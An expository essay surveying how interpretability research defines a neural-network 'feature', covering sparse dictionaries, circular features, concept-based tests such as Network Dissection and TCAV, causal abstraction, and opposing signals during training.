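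In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar definition and two scores for judging a trained dictionary. They call a set of directions "representational atoms" if each activation vector is a sum of at most K of them and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two directions, which is 0 if they are all perpendicular and 1 if any two are parallel. If μ < 1/(2K − 1), each activation vector has only one description with K or fewer atoms.

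Hu and colleagues measure angles in adjusted coordinates, which they calculate from the dictionary. Unlike ordinary angles, these stay the same under the linear transformations that can leave a network's outputs unchanged.

The three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier superposition example show what goes wrong when the overlap is too large. Their coherence is 0.5. For K = 1 the limit is 1, so they pass. For K = 2 the limit is 1/3, so they fail. The three directions add up to zero, so a photograph with sky and wheel at strength 1 has the same activation vector as one with fur at strength −1. (Hu and colleagues allow negative strengths in their own autoencoder.)

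This condition quickly becomes strict as K grows. For K = 3, the limit is 0.2, so all directions must be at least 78.5 degrees apart. For K = 50, it is about 0.01, or 89.4 degrees. The Welch bound, a classical result in geometry, implies that a dictionary many times larger than its layer can't keep every overlap that small. In a layer of 2,304 dimensions, such a dictionary can't meet the limit once K exceeds 24.

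Hu and colleagues therefore use quantiles, which ignore the worst cases. For a share q, let K_q be the smallest number of atoms that suffices for at least that share of inputs, and let μ_q be an overlap that at least that share of pairs of atoms do not exceed. The stability score is the largest q for which μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1). For example, if 95% of inputs use at most three atoms and 95% of pairs overlap by less than 0.2, stability is at least 95%. The other score, fidelity, is the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary reproduces (R²).

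Hu and colleagues found that single neurons in three language models had high fidelity but low stability, and that existing public autoencoders were more stable but less faithful. They then trained several kinds of autoencoder on a range of models. Their own design, BiJumpReLU, sets a latent to zero unless its value is above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. The table gives average scores over six layers of Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on Wikipedia text.

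| Autoencoder | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (public, larger version) | 75.52% | 67.43% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 75.46% | 85.58% |
| TopK, which keeps the 50 largest latents | 88.68% | 39.34% |
| JumpReLU, with one learned threshold | 94.91% | 98.41% |
| BiJumpReLU, with two learned thresholds | 97.25% | 99.78% |

BiJumpReLU had the best average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset, including two image generators. Its stability was always above 98%, though its fidelity fell to 85.50% on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

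These are good results, but TopK's low stability score comes mostly from the decision to keep 50 latents. If every input used 50 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the score would be about 37%. The comparison with Gemma Scope is also slightly uneven, because Hu and colleagues used it as published but trained the others on activations from the dataset used in the test.

A score of 99.78% also doesn't mean that the description is unique, because the proof needs every pair to stay below the limit. The trained dictionaries for this model have about 221,000 entries, which make more than 24 billion pairs, and over 50 million of those could exceed the limit at that score. Hu and colleagues also give a theorem to support thresholds, but it concerns an autoencoder that already has the right weights, which training might not find.

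### Exact units and human concepts

Even if a sparse description is unique, its parts need not be recognizable things like sky, wheels or mentions of tennis. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats the claim that representations are linear as logically independent of the claim that their parts are interpretable. Hu and colleagues similarly regard a unique decomposition as necessary, but not sufficient, for each atom to have a single meaning.

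The two do seem to be correlated. For each autoencoder and layer, Hu and colleagues sampled ten atoms and up to ten inputs that activated each one, and recorded the share of inputs that fitted one common idea. Across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder, the rank correlation between this share and stability was 0.71.

Hu and colleagues then worked in the other direction, from human concepts to atoms. In the HowNet database, experts have broken word meanings down into small units called sememes. The researchers took 2,135 of these, each with a list of matching words and phrases, and looked across all layers for the atom whose activating entries best matched each list. A single atom matched the list almost completely for only about 1% of sememes. Most sememes needed a combination of more than six atoms.

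The 1% is more convincing than the success of the combinations. A program built each combination by repeatedly adding whichever atom most improved the match, and for the smallest model it could choose from up to 3.8 million atoms, so some improvement was inevitable. Hu and colleagues checked that combinations spread over more layers did no better than others, but that doesn't rule out chance matches among so many candidates. HowNet's lists also contain some errors and omissions, and another list of concepts might fit better.

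Even so, the result matters for the definition, because a concept that people already have may have no atom of its own. The exact units of an image classifier might be a pale gradient near the horizon, a saturated blue at the top edge and several others, with "sky" corresponding only to a combination of them. Someone who asked whether the classifier had learned "sky" would then get an answer about those units instead. The result is still compatible with most atoms having a clear description. In Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries, for instance, some latents respond to mechanical bearings and others to trade tariffs.

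By Carnap's standards, that doesn't rule out the definition, because a theory of atoms might explain more than a theory of everyday features. But people would still need a word for what they now call the sky feature.

### Features with more than one dimension

All of this assumes that each feature has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports apparent exceptions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do those for the months. A circle needs at least two dimensions, but any two perpendicular directions in its plane describe it equally well.

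Engels and colleagues define a feature with n dimensions as a function that assigns n numbers to each input in some set, on which the feature is active. To rule out bundles of simpler features, they call it reducible if one can rotate and shift the axes so that the numbers split into two parts, a and b, that meet either of these conditions:

- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b);
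- the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and b is zero throughout one of them, so p(a, b) = w · p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), where w is between 0 and 1 and δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves this. The latitude and longitude of a place might be reducible in the first way. The breed of a dog might be reducible in the second, if each breed has its own number and only one of these numbers is above zero at a time.

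A circle of weekdays fails the first condition under any rotation, because a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. Read strictly, the second condition would make even seven separate points on a circle reducible, since a line can pass through two of them. Engels and colleagues instead measure degrees of reducibility with two indices. One is the least information that a and b give about each other under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. On a ranking that combined the two, the circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 came 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups of latents. Engels and colleagues say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable groups.

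Engels and colleagues found better evidence that the circles matter by changing where activations sit on them. They gave models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation for the day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation vector for that word. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

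The circle's two coordinates are almost always active together, which violates the uniqueness theorem's richness condition, so the theorem gives no basis for choosing one pair of axes over another. The natural fix is to treat the whole plane as one unit. Engels and colleagues do this in their revised superposition hypothesis, which describes an activation vector as a sum of a few irreducible features, each in its own small subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the others.

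Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this repair gives up little. In his view, Elhage and colleagues' description of linear representations treated two claims as one, that features have one dimension and that they behave linearly, and only the second is essential. Behaving linearly means that features combine by addition and that scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature stronger. A circle can satisfy both requirements if the angle gives the day and the distance from zero gives the strength. Each day then has its own ray, which acts like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, but there are infinitely many rays and no reason to prefer any of them.

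Olah suggests a test for whether such a circle is one feature or several that occur together. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues report a very similar result in Mistral 7B, where "very early on" a given day lies closer to the day before and "very late on" it closer to the day after.

Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary one-dimensional features can also produce such shapes. They took twelve month-related latents from one autoencoder and recorded how strongly each of the 366 calendar dates activated them. The strengths alone, without the directions, formed a loop, since neighbouring dates activate similar latents. A loop is therefore compatible with their theory, but the experiment doesn't show that the network treats the twelve latents as separate, and they picked the latents by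 inspection.

The reply is also limited because Peng and colleagues' definition requires any 2K directions to be independent. For K of two or more, twelve month directions therefore can't all lie in one plane. The loop would have to extend into more than two dimensions and would look flat only from some angles. That is possible, and Anthropic's note warns against dismissing the smaller dimensions of such shapes as noise. But in the weekday experiments a single plane was nearly enough to control the answer, which supports treating the circle as the unit, at least for that task.

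An autoencoder's output may not determine how many features a network has. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that an autoencoder can represent a curved shape either with a small group of latents that together span it or with many latents that each cover a small stretch. They conclude that geometric objects, and not only directions, should be the basic units of interpretability. The same loop of months could count as one feature, two axes or twelve latents, and the uniqueness theorem determines the count only if the twelve latents sometimes occur separately and in enough combinations.

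## Defining a feature by a human concept and its effect on the network

Researchers can also start from a human concept such as "sky", which may not match any unit of a sparse description, and look for a part of the network that corresponds to it. By this definition, a classifier has a sky feature if some part of it is active when a photograph shows sky, and if altering that part changes how the classifier treats the photograph. This is probably the closest definition to what researchers mean when they say a network has learned something. But it relies on people to decide which photographs show sky, and it needs a rule for what counts as a part.

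### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives two conditions. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets both:

- Coactivation: the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

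These two conditions match people's ability to recognize instances of a concept they have learned and to solve problems with it. A child who has learned addition, for example, can do sums they have never seen. A part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can't add without it. The part can be a variable, a parameter or a combination of these, so directions qualify as well as units. Neither condition is enough alone, because a direction might respond reliably to sky but have no effect on later layers, and later layers might depend on a direction unrelated to sky.

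Barez and colleagues give a similar definition in their survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. They define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space whose activation predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to that concept. The structure can be a direction or a curved shape, such as a circle representing the days of the week. A concept is "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" identifiable in different contexts, and it need not have a natural description in human language.

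But Barez and colleagues also say they use "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret, so it is unclear whether the non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found would count as features. Freiesleben's conditions avoid this problem by covering only concepts that at least one person uses and can communicate about.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a structure that meets their definition may be only one of several that represent the same concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and other ways. So researchers can use the definition to check whether a given direction is a sky feature, but not to count how many sky features there are.

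### Scoring the match with labelled regions

In 2017, Bau and colleagues made coactivation measurable for images with Network Dissection, a method that Freiesleben describes and criticizes. It examines channels, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at different positions in an image. A channel's activations form a rough map of where in the image it responds. Annotators outline the regions that show a concept, such as sky or a wheel. The researchers then divide the overlap between the labelled region and the area where the channel is most active by the total area the two cover. If this score, called intersection over union, exceeds 0.04, the channel counts as a detector for the concept.

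Suppose annotators have marked 40,000 of the 200,000 pixels in a set of photographs as sky. A channel's highest activations cover 10,000 pixels, 8,000 of which are sky. Together the two regions cover 40,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 42,000 pixels, so the score is 8,000/42,000 = 0.19. The table compares this channel with two others.

| Channel | Active pixels | Of these, sky | Score | Passes at 0.02 | Passes at 0.04 | Passes at 0.10 |
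|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active mostly on sky | 10,000 | 8,000 | 0.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active at random | 25,000 | 5,000 | 0.083 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Active only on the brightest sky | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.025 | Yes | No | No |

At a cutoff of 0.04, the random channel counts as a sky detector, because a fifth of all pixels are sky and it hits some of them by chance. The channel that fires only on sky does not count as one, because it covers so little of the sky. Raising the cutoff to 0.10 excludes the random channel, and lowering it to 0.02 admits the channel that fires only on sky, but no single cutoff does both.

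Chance matches like this one are less likely when the active area is small. Bau and colleagues also checked for them by rotating the axes so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The matches got worse, which is good evidence that individual channels correspond to human concepts better than arbitrary directions do.

Freiesleben still objects that even the best examples Bau and colleagues show score only about 0.3, and that they do not explain why they chose a cutoff of 0.04. In ResNet, which they found the most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units pass for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, yet as many as 37 units match "airplane". These are fair criticisms of the claim that each concept has its own unit. But a low score is weak evidence that a unit has nothing to do with a concept, as the last row of the table shows.

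Overlap also doesn't show what a unit does in the network. In a follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed units and measured the change in accuracy. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little to the network's ability to recognize airplanes, but this doesn't follow. If the units are redundant, removing all of them might do great harm even though removing one would do little.

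### Directions from a user's own examples

Network Dissection needs a dataset with outlined regions and tests one channel at a time. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs only example images and can find a direction that involves many units. Freiesleben treats TCAV as evidence that networks learn some human concepts, regardless of where they store them.

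To test for "sky", a user collects photographs that show sky and others that don't, usually random ones. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two sets of activation vectors, and the direction perpendicular to this boundary is the concept vector. The user then checks whether moving the activations slightly along this vector would raise the network's score for "plane". If it would do so for 90 out of 100 photographs of planes, the TCAV score is 0.9.

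In a layer with hundreds of units, a flat boundary can usually separate any two small sets of photographs, even two random sets, so the procedure always produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure many times with different random images. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction.

The test can rule out a direction that has no consistent effect, but it can't show that the direction stands for the intended concept. Freiesleben gives the example of a user who wants a vector for "basketball" but whose examples contain no other orange objects. The vector may then represent "orange", just as a vector for "sky" may represent blueness. Adding photographs of blue walls and grey skies would help separate sky from blueness, but users can only correct for confusions they have thought of. TCAV also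 can't discover concepts that people don't have, because nobody could supply the examples.

Whether TCAV establishes functional role is also debatable. TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to a small change along the vector, which is more than a correlation, but the network might never use that direction by itself on real photographs. Barez and colleagues say that such methods generally do not provide causal evidence about what a concept does in the model's computation.

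### Concepts without sharp edges

Both methods assume that someone can sort images into those that show the concept and those that don't. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by defining a concept as a set of data points. A group of autoencoder latents then "detects" sky if all of them are active on every sky photograph. This is easy to satisfy, since a latent that is always active detects every concept. The group "separates" sky if, in addition, at least one latent is inactive on every photograph without sky.

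This makes some questions about concepts precise enough to prove things about them. Each latent of a ReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where a whole group is active is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. Suppose that blue daytime skies lie at 1 along some line in the activation space, brick walls at 2 and orange sunsets at 3. Then no group of latents can separate "sky" from everything else, because any such region that contains both kinds of sky also contains the walls. A group could still separate "daytime sky" or "sunset" individually.

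Zhang and colleagues also point out that whether a unit is polysemantic depends on human vocabulary. A unit that is active for tigers and cars counts as polysemantic because we have no word for the set of tigers and cars.

The weakness of this approach is that many visual concepts don't have definite sets of members. A photograph of a bird against pale haze is a borderline case of sky, and examining it more closely won't settle whether it counts. A researcher can replace the yes-or-no label with a number, since activations also come in degrees, but then has to say what the number measures, such as the area of the sky, how blue it is, or how confident a person is that it is sky. In the bird photograph, the area is large, but the blue is faint and the confidence is low.

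Many attributes also depend on context. A beak that is long for a sparrow would be short for a heron, and a white wing may look grey in the shade. Barez and colleagues allow for context in their definition of a concept. Their example is the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river depending on the sentence, but they expect the concept of a financial institution to stay the same across sentences. This works less well for "long" than for "bank", because context moves the boundary of a single concept rather than selecting one of two fairly clear ones.

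Annotators disagree about whether a concept applies. Caltech-UCSD Birds, a standard collection of bird photographs, has yes-or-no labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, along with the annotators' ratings of how certain they were. Koh and colleagues used it to train networks that predict a bird's attributes before its species. They found the individual labels too noisy and replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most photographs of a species had the label "black wings", all of them got it. The new labels are consistent, but they describe the species and may be wrong about the bird in the picture.

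Disagreement limits how well any part of a network can match the labels. Suppose one annotator marks 300 photographs as showing sky, another marks 260, and they agree on 220. Their overlap is 220/(300 + 260 − 220) = 0.65. A unit that matched the first annotator perfectly would score only 0.65 against the second. It would make more sense to compare a unit's score with the annotators' agreement than with a fixed cutoff such as 0.04. (Researchers who sort images by eye without labels have the same problem, but no record of it.)

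The definition is still useful despite its vagueness. If a direction separates the clear cases, and still does so wherever one reasonably draws the line, it is fair to say that the direction responds to sky. By Carnap's standards, the definition is largely similar to the everyday concept but inexact, because two careful people can still disagree about the bird.

### Pairs that differ in one concept

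Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by working with language, because it is easy to write two texts that differ in only one respect. Park and colleagues (2024) use such pairs to define what a direction for a concept is. Barez and colleagues cite their paper for the hypothesis that concepts correspond to linear directions.

Take the change from male to female, which turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". A language model has a vector v for each word it can produce. The concept has a direction **g** among these vectors if the two words in every such pair differ by a positive multiple of **g**:

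v(queen) − v(king) = a**g** and v(woman) − v(man) = b**g**, with a and b above zero.

A separate definition covers the vectors that represent the text so far, which might be "He is the ruler of the country" or "She is the ruler of the country". A direction among these vectors represents the concept if moving along it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting unrelated choices, such as the odds of the English "king" against the French "roi". Park and colleagues prove that directions for output words can be used to measure a concept in a text, and that directions for texts can be used to change it.

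This definition has two advantages over collections of examples. Nobody has to decide how female a borderline text is, because the pairs are clear by construction, and the definition includes the effect on the output. But someone still has to know which concepts can vary separately, and natural data may not show this. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can determine from them which of the two a direction represents.

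Pairs that differ in only one respect are harder to make with photographs. Replacing the sky behind a plane with a grey wall also changes the image's colour and brightness, and perhaps how far away the plane appears.

### How any network can match any algorithm

Testing functional role by removing part of a network can also mislead, because the removal can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the concept. Many researchers therefore use a stricter test called causal abstraction. They write a simple algorithm that solves the task and check whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's variables.

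*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the paper's small hand-built network, two units receive the first pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂. One computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the other ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both units output zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ. The two units therefore encode the variable "the first pair matches" together, but neither encodes it alone.

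To test such a claim, a researcher runs the network on a second input, copies the activations of these two units into the run on the first input, and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions over many inputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many units, so the researcher applies a reversible map to the layer's activations, swaps part of the result, and applies the inverse map.

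The choice of map turns out to matter enormously. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it. Besides solving the task, the network has to meet four conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as digital images are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
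- every layer has activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

If every input has its own activation vector, the vector identifies the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can use it to look up any property of that input. The map can also send altered activations to whatever point produces the output the algorithm requires. The map is then performing the algorithm, so a match between the algorithm and the network gives no information about how the network solves the task.

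Experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. Sutter and colleagues used another neural network as the map and tried it on networks with random weights, which can't solve any task. For the task with two pairs, they reached over 80% accuracy. They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm, which has a variable for the order of the names, matched even untrained models perfectly. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

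Freiesleben's conditions face a serious objection if "part of the model" can mean any function of its activations. An untrained classifier would then have a part that is active exactly when there is sky, and changing that part would change the output as changing a sky feature should. Definitions based on data alone have a similar "any function" problem, but here even a successful experiment on the network doesn't rule out such a part.

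### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept that the allowed maps must be limited. They say a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of allowed maps, and that the choice of class should depend on what we want from the explanation. Researchers usually choose linear maps. For a network trained on the task with two pairs, earlier work had found no set of individual units that matched the algorithm, but rotating the axes of a layer was enough to reveal a match. Information that a linear map can extract is also plausibly easy for the next layer to use.

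But linearity is an assumption about networks, and some small ones violate it. Geiger and colleagues cite recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols by storing each symbol's position in the size of its vector. As of 2025, they knew of no causal variable in a large pretrained language model that required a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes gave a higher accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task, so a linear map may also perform part of the task itself. They suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features in question are linear. They are inclined to believe that features are linear, but admit that they can't formally justify this.

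A better safeguard may be to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names, the maps worked well on new sentences with those names but had low accuracy on sentences with other names. A map that had found how the model represents the order of names should have worked on both, so ordinary test data with familiar names was not enough. For the sky feature, one could train the map on photographs of planes and ships and test it on birds. This makes the claim much easier to refute, though the researcher still has to judge how different the new inputs should be.

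### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) had earlier proposed three criteria that draw on philosophical theories of representation. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. The first two are close to coactivation and functional role. Harding proposes testing for use by removing the information from the activations, and for misrepresentation by correcting it.

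Misrepresentation matters because researchers also want to explain errors. Harding imagines a language model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. Whether or not it is true, this explanation makes sense only if some part of the model can represent a noun as a verb.

The criterion exposes a weakness in coactivation. Suppose a direction is active for skies and also for a dog in front of a blue wall, which the classifier then labels a plane. Researchers could say that the direction represents sky and is wrongly active for the dog, or that it represents blueness and is correctly active. If they may always choose the second kind of description, they can make any direction match some concept perfectly, and no activation will count as a mistake.

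Geiger and colleagues find the same problem with algorithms. If a network follows an algorithm on all inputs but one, a second algorithm with an exception for that input fits the network better. They suggest two reasons for preferring the first algorithm. A simpler algorithm may better predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, and a larger system may tend to correct the odd response as an error. The second reason is only of limited help with the sky feature, because training corrects a classifier for labelling a dog as a plane, but the training labels don't record whether an image contains sky.

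Restricting the definition to linear maps keeps it from being trivial and offers another way to account for misrepresentation. *Use and usability* (2026) explains that if only linearly decodable information counts as usable, even the best possible decoder will make some mistakes, which one may regard as misrepresentations.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to Harding's criteria. The first is that the criteria depend on a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. A sky direction might count as a representation when the network separates planes from cars but not when it separates cats from dogs, even if its activations are the same in both. The second is that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so misrepresentation need not be one of the criteria. Neither objection defeats Harding's claim, because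 she offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory and not as necessary and sufficient conditions. But without the possibility of error, it would be hard to say why the direction represents sky and not everything that activates it.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues approach the problem from causal inference. Although their own definition of a feature is purely geometric, they argue that claims about what a feature means or does need causal standards. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before. Applied to the sky feature, the questions are:

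- Association: is the direction more active on photographs with sky?
- Intervention: does changing the direction's activation change how often the network answers "plane"?
- Counterfactual: would the network have called this particular photograph a plane if the direction had been inactive?

Joshi and colleagues use refusal in language models as an example. If activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that one can read refusal from that layer. If adding a vector to the activations makes the model refuse more often, the vector can control refusal, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. The vector may mix several concepts, or other vectors may work equally well. The evidence would be stronger if the vector had the same effect on other kinds of input, affected refusal specifically, and fit with the rest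 of the model's computation.

Some researchers regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for questions about a single direction, because a researcher can run the same photograph through the network again with only that direction changed and the weights as before. The difficulty is deciding what it means for a sky direction to be "inactive". Setting it to zero, to its average, or to its value on a similar photograph without sky may give different answers, and some of these changes may produce activations that no real photograph would.

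In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. In roughly half, the wording could suggest a higher step on the ladder than the method had reached. For example, researchers might write that a layer "encodes" a concept when they had only shown that a classifier could predict it from the layer's activations. The figure depends on how the annotators read such verbs, which researchers often use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

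## Leaving the feature undefined and showing examples

Rosenfeld and Risteski describe a "sky" feature without ever defining it. They show photographs that plainly have it and track what happens to those photographs during training. Definitions based on data, on sparse descriptions and on human concepts all get some cases wrong or leave them open. The best argument for doing without a definition is that some findings about features don't depend on those cases.

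### Finding the photographs whose loss changes most

Rosenfeld and Risteski wanted to explain why training is often unstable. Networks learn by reducing the loss, a number that measures how wrong they are. For a network that classifies photographs, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A photograph has a loss of 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Rosenfeld and Risteski recorded the loss on each training photograph separately during gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting the weights step by step, whereas researchers mostly watch the average over all photographs.

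Suppose one training step makes the network more likely to answer "plane" whenever there is blue sky. For a plane in the sky, the probability of the right answer might rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so the loss falls by about 2.2. For a bird in the sky, it might drop from 0.9 to 0.1, so the loss rises by the same amount. The next step may do the reverse. Rosenfeld and Risteski call features like blue sky opposing signals, because a change in the weights that helps one group of photographs harms the other. They found that the losses on the two groups swing back and forth by growing amounts. The groups are small, so the swings barely change the average loss at first, but eventually it jumps too.

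They find the groups as follows:

1. Record the loss on every training photograph at each step.
2. Pick a step, and take the photographs whose loss rose most and those whose loss fell most.
3. Sort these photographs into groups by eye, since several features may be involved at once.
4. Show twenty photographs from each group, and plot the group's loss over training.

Besides sky, the groups include cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights. Largely the same photographs have the largest changes in loss at successive steps, and the losses on each pair of groups keep moving in opposite directions. Chance would not produce this pattern. Finding extremes at a single step would prove nothing by itself, because some photographs always have the largest changes.

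### Why they give no definition

Rosenfeld and Risteski do not try to define exactly what a feature is or what makes an example an outlier with respect to it. One reason is that it is often unclear whether a feature is present. At each step the loss rises on about half of all training photographs, and they think many of these contain a small component of the features that the outliers show clearly. On that view, the photograph of a bird against pale haze has a little of the sky feature, as do many others.

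They also see no clear threshold for calling a photograph an outlier. The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2024 adds a measurement that illustrates this. In a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the changes in loss over one step formed a bell-shaped curve with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The table compares the share of photographs far from the mean with the share an exact normal curve would give. Its counts are based on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

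| Change in loss, in standard deviations from the mean | Share of photographs | Photographs in 50,000 | Photographs in 50,000 under a normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 5.5% | 2,750 | 2,275 |
| More than 3 | 1.5% | 750 | 135 |
| More than 4 | 0.5% | 250 | 3 |

There are far more extreme photographs than a normal curve would produce, which is good evidence that outliers exist. But these figures give no basis for choosing one cutoff over another. A limit of three standard deviations would give three times as many outliers as a limit of four.

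The groups also change during training. Rosenfeld and Risteski plot only the most dominant pair in each phase, but they say the same pattern occurs for many features at once and at several scales. Whether something is an opposing signal depends on the network's internal representation and the labels, so two architectures may have different outliers in the same data.

To illustrate this last point, Rosenfeld and Risteski trained a small network to reproduce a Chebyshev polynomial, a smooth, wavy curve such as 4x³ − 3x, from evenly spaced values of x between −1 and 1. No input in such a dataset is unusual, yet the same alternating losses appeared. The opposing groups were a small interval of x-values and its neighbours, all between −1 and −0.5. They infer that some of the network's activations have a strong influence only for the more negative inputs. Nobody could have found this group by examining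 the inputs alone, because the way the network processes them sets it apart.

Text is a partial exception, because language models read it as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), and an exact rule can sometimes be written in terms of those tokens. When Rosenfeld and Risteski trained the language model GPT-2, one pair of opposing groups consisted of sequences with a colon as the second-to-last token. The last token was "the" in one group and a line break in the other. Another pair differed in whether a closing quotation mark came before or after the full stop, since writers follow both conventions. A simple text search could find all these sequences. However, the rule describes only the text, not how the network responds to it. It covers every colon followed by a line break, including those where the context makes the line break obvious, and the network's loss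 may swing on only some of them.

Some of these reasons count against a definition more than others. A definition can mention both the network and the training step. For example, a photograph could count as an outlier for a given network at step 500 if its loss changed by more than four standard deviations. The number four is arbitrary, but the rule is exact and other people could apply it. It would identify the extreme photographs but not the feature they share. Rosenfeld and Risteski have no rule for sorting photographs into groups such as "sky" and "wheels", so this part of the procedure relies entirely on recognizing what the photographs have in common.

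In the conference version, Rosenfeld and Risteski shorten the discussion to one paragraph and move the polynomial's figure to an appendix, but they keep the same argument and all the reasons for it.

### What clear cases can establish

A person can show that tall people exist by pointing to a few, without saying how tall one has to be. Rosenfeld and Risteski's main claim is also that something exists, namely pairs of groups whose losses move in opposite directions and strongly affect training. If twenty obvious photographs of planes in the sky and twenty of other things in the sky behave this way, a stricter or looser meaning of "sky" would not change that. A definition would add an arbitrary boundary without making the finding more certain. This seems right, and it is a better argument for leaving the feature undefined than the claim that features are impossible to define.

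However, it doesn't cover their claims that opposing signals are pervasive and that the most influential ones grow more complex during training, from plain colours to textures. The first claim requires counting the signals, and the second requires ranking them by complexity. They support the first by reporting that the pattern appeared in every kind of network they tried, though with different groups in a different order. This shows that opposing signals are not peculiar to one network, but not how many there are or what share of the data they affect. The second claim rests on their impression of the photographs. It is plausible, but someone who grouped the photographs differently might disagree.

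### Checks on sorting by eye

Rosenfeld and Risteski deny that sorting photographs by eye is cherry-picking, and they published unsorted photographs. They trained three kinds of network (a ResNet-18, a VGG-11 and a vision transformer), each from three random starting points. For steps 100, 250, 500 and 750 of every run, they show the 24 photographs whose loss rose most and the 24 whose loss fell most. This makes 1,728 photographs, some of which may be repeats. They consider the groupings "immediate, even if not totally objective".

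Each picture comes with its true class and the network's predictions before and after the step. These predictions are perhaps the most useful part. If many photographs with blue backgrounds all switch to "plane" in a single step, then what the viewer sees in common among them also affects the network's predictions. But Rosenfeld and Risteski don't report having anyone else sort the pictures, so readers have to judge for themselves how obvious the groups are. They also note that the vision transformer's features are less obviously aligned with human perception, so sorting by eye is presumably least reliable for that network.

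Their other check was to measure two further quantities for several pairs of groups:

- The gradient norm, which is how steeply the loss on a photograph changes as the weights change.
- The curvature, which is how quickly that slope itself changes along the direction in which the overall loss curves most.

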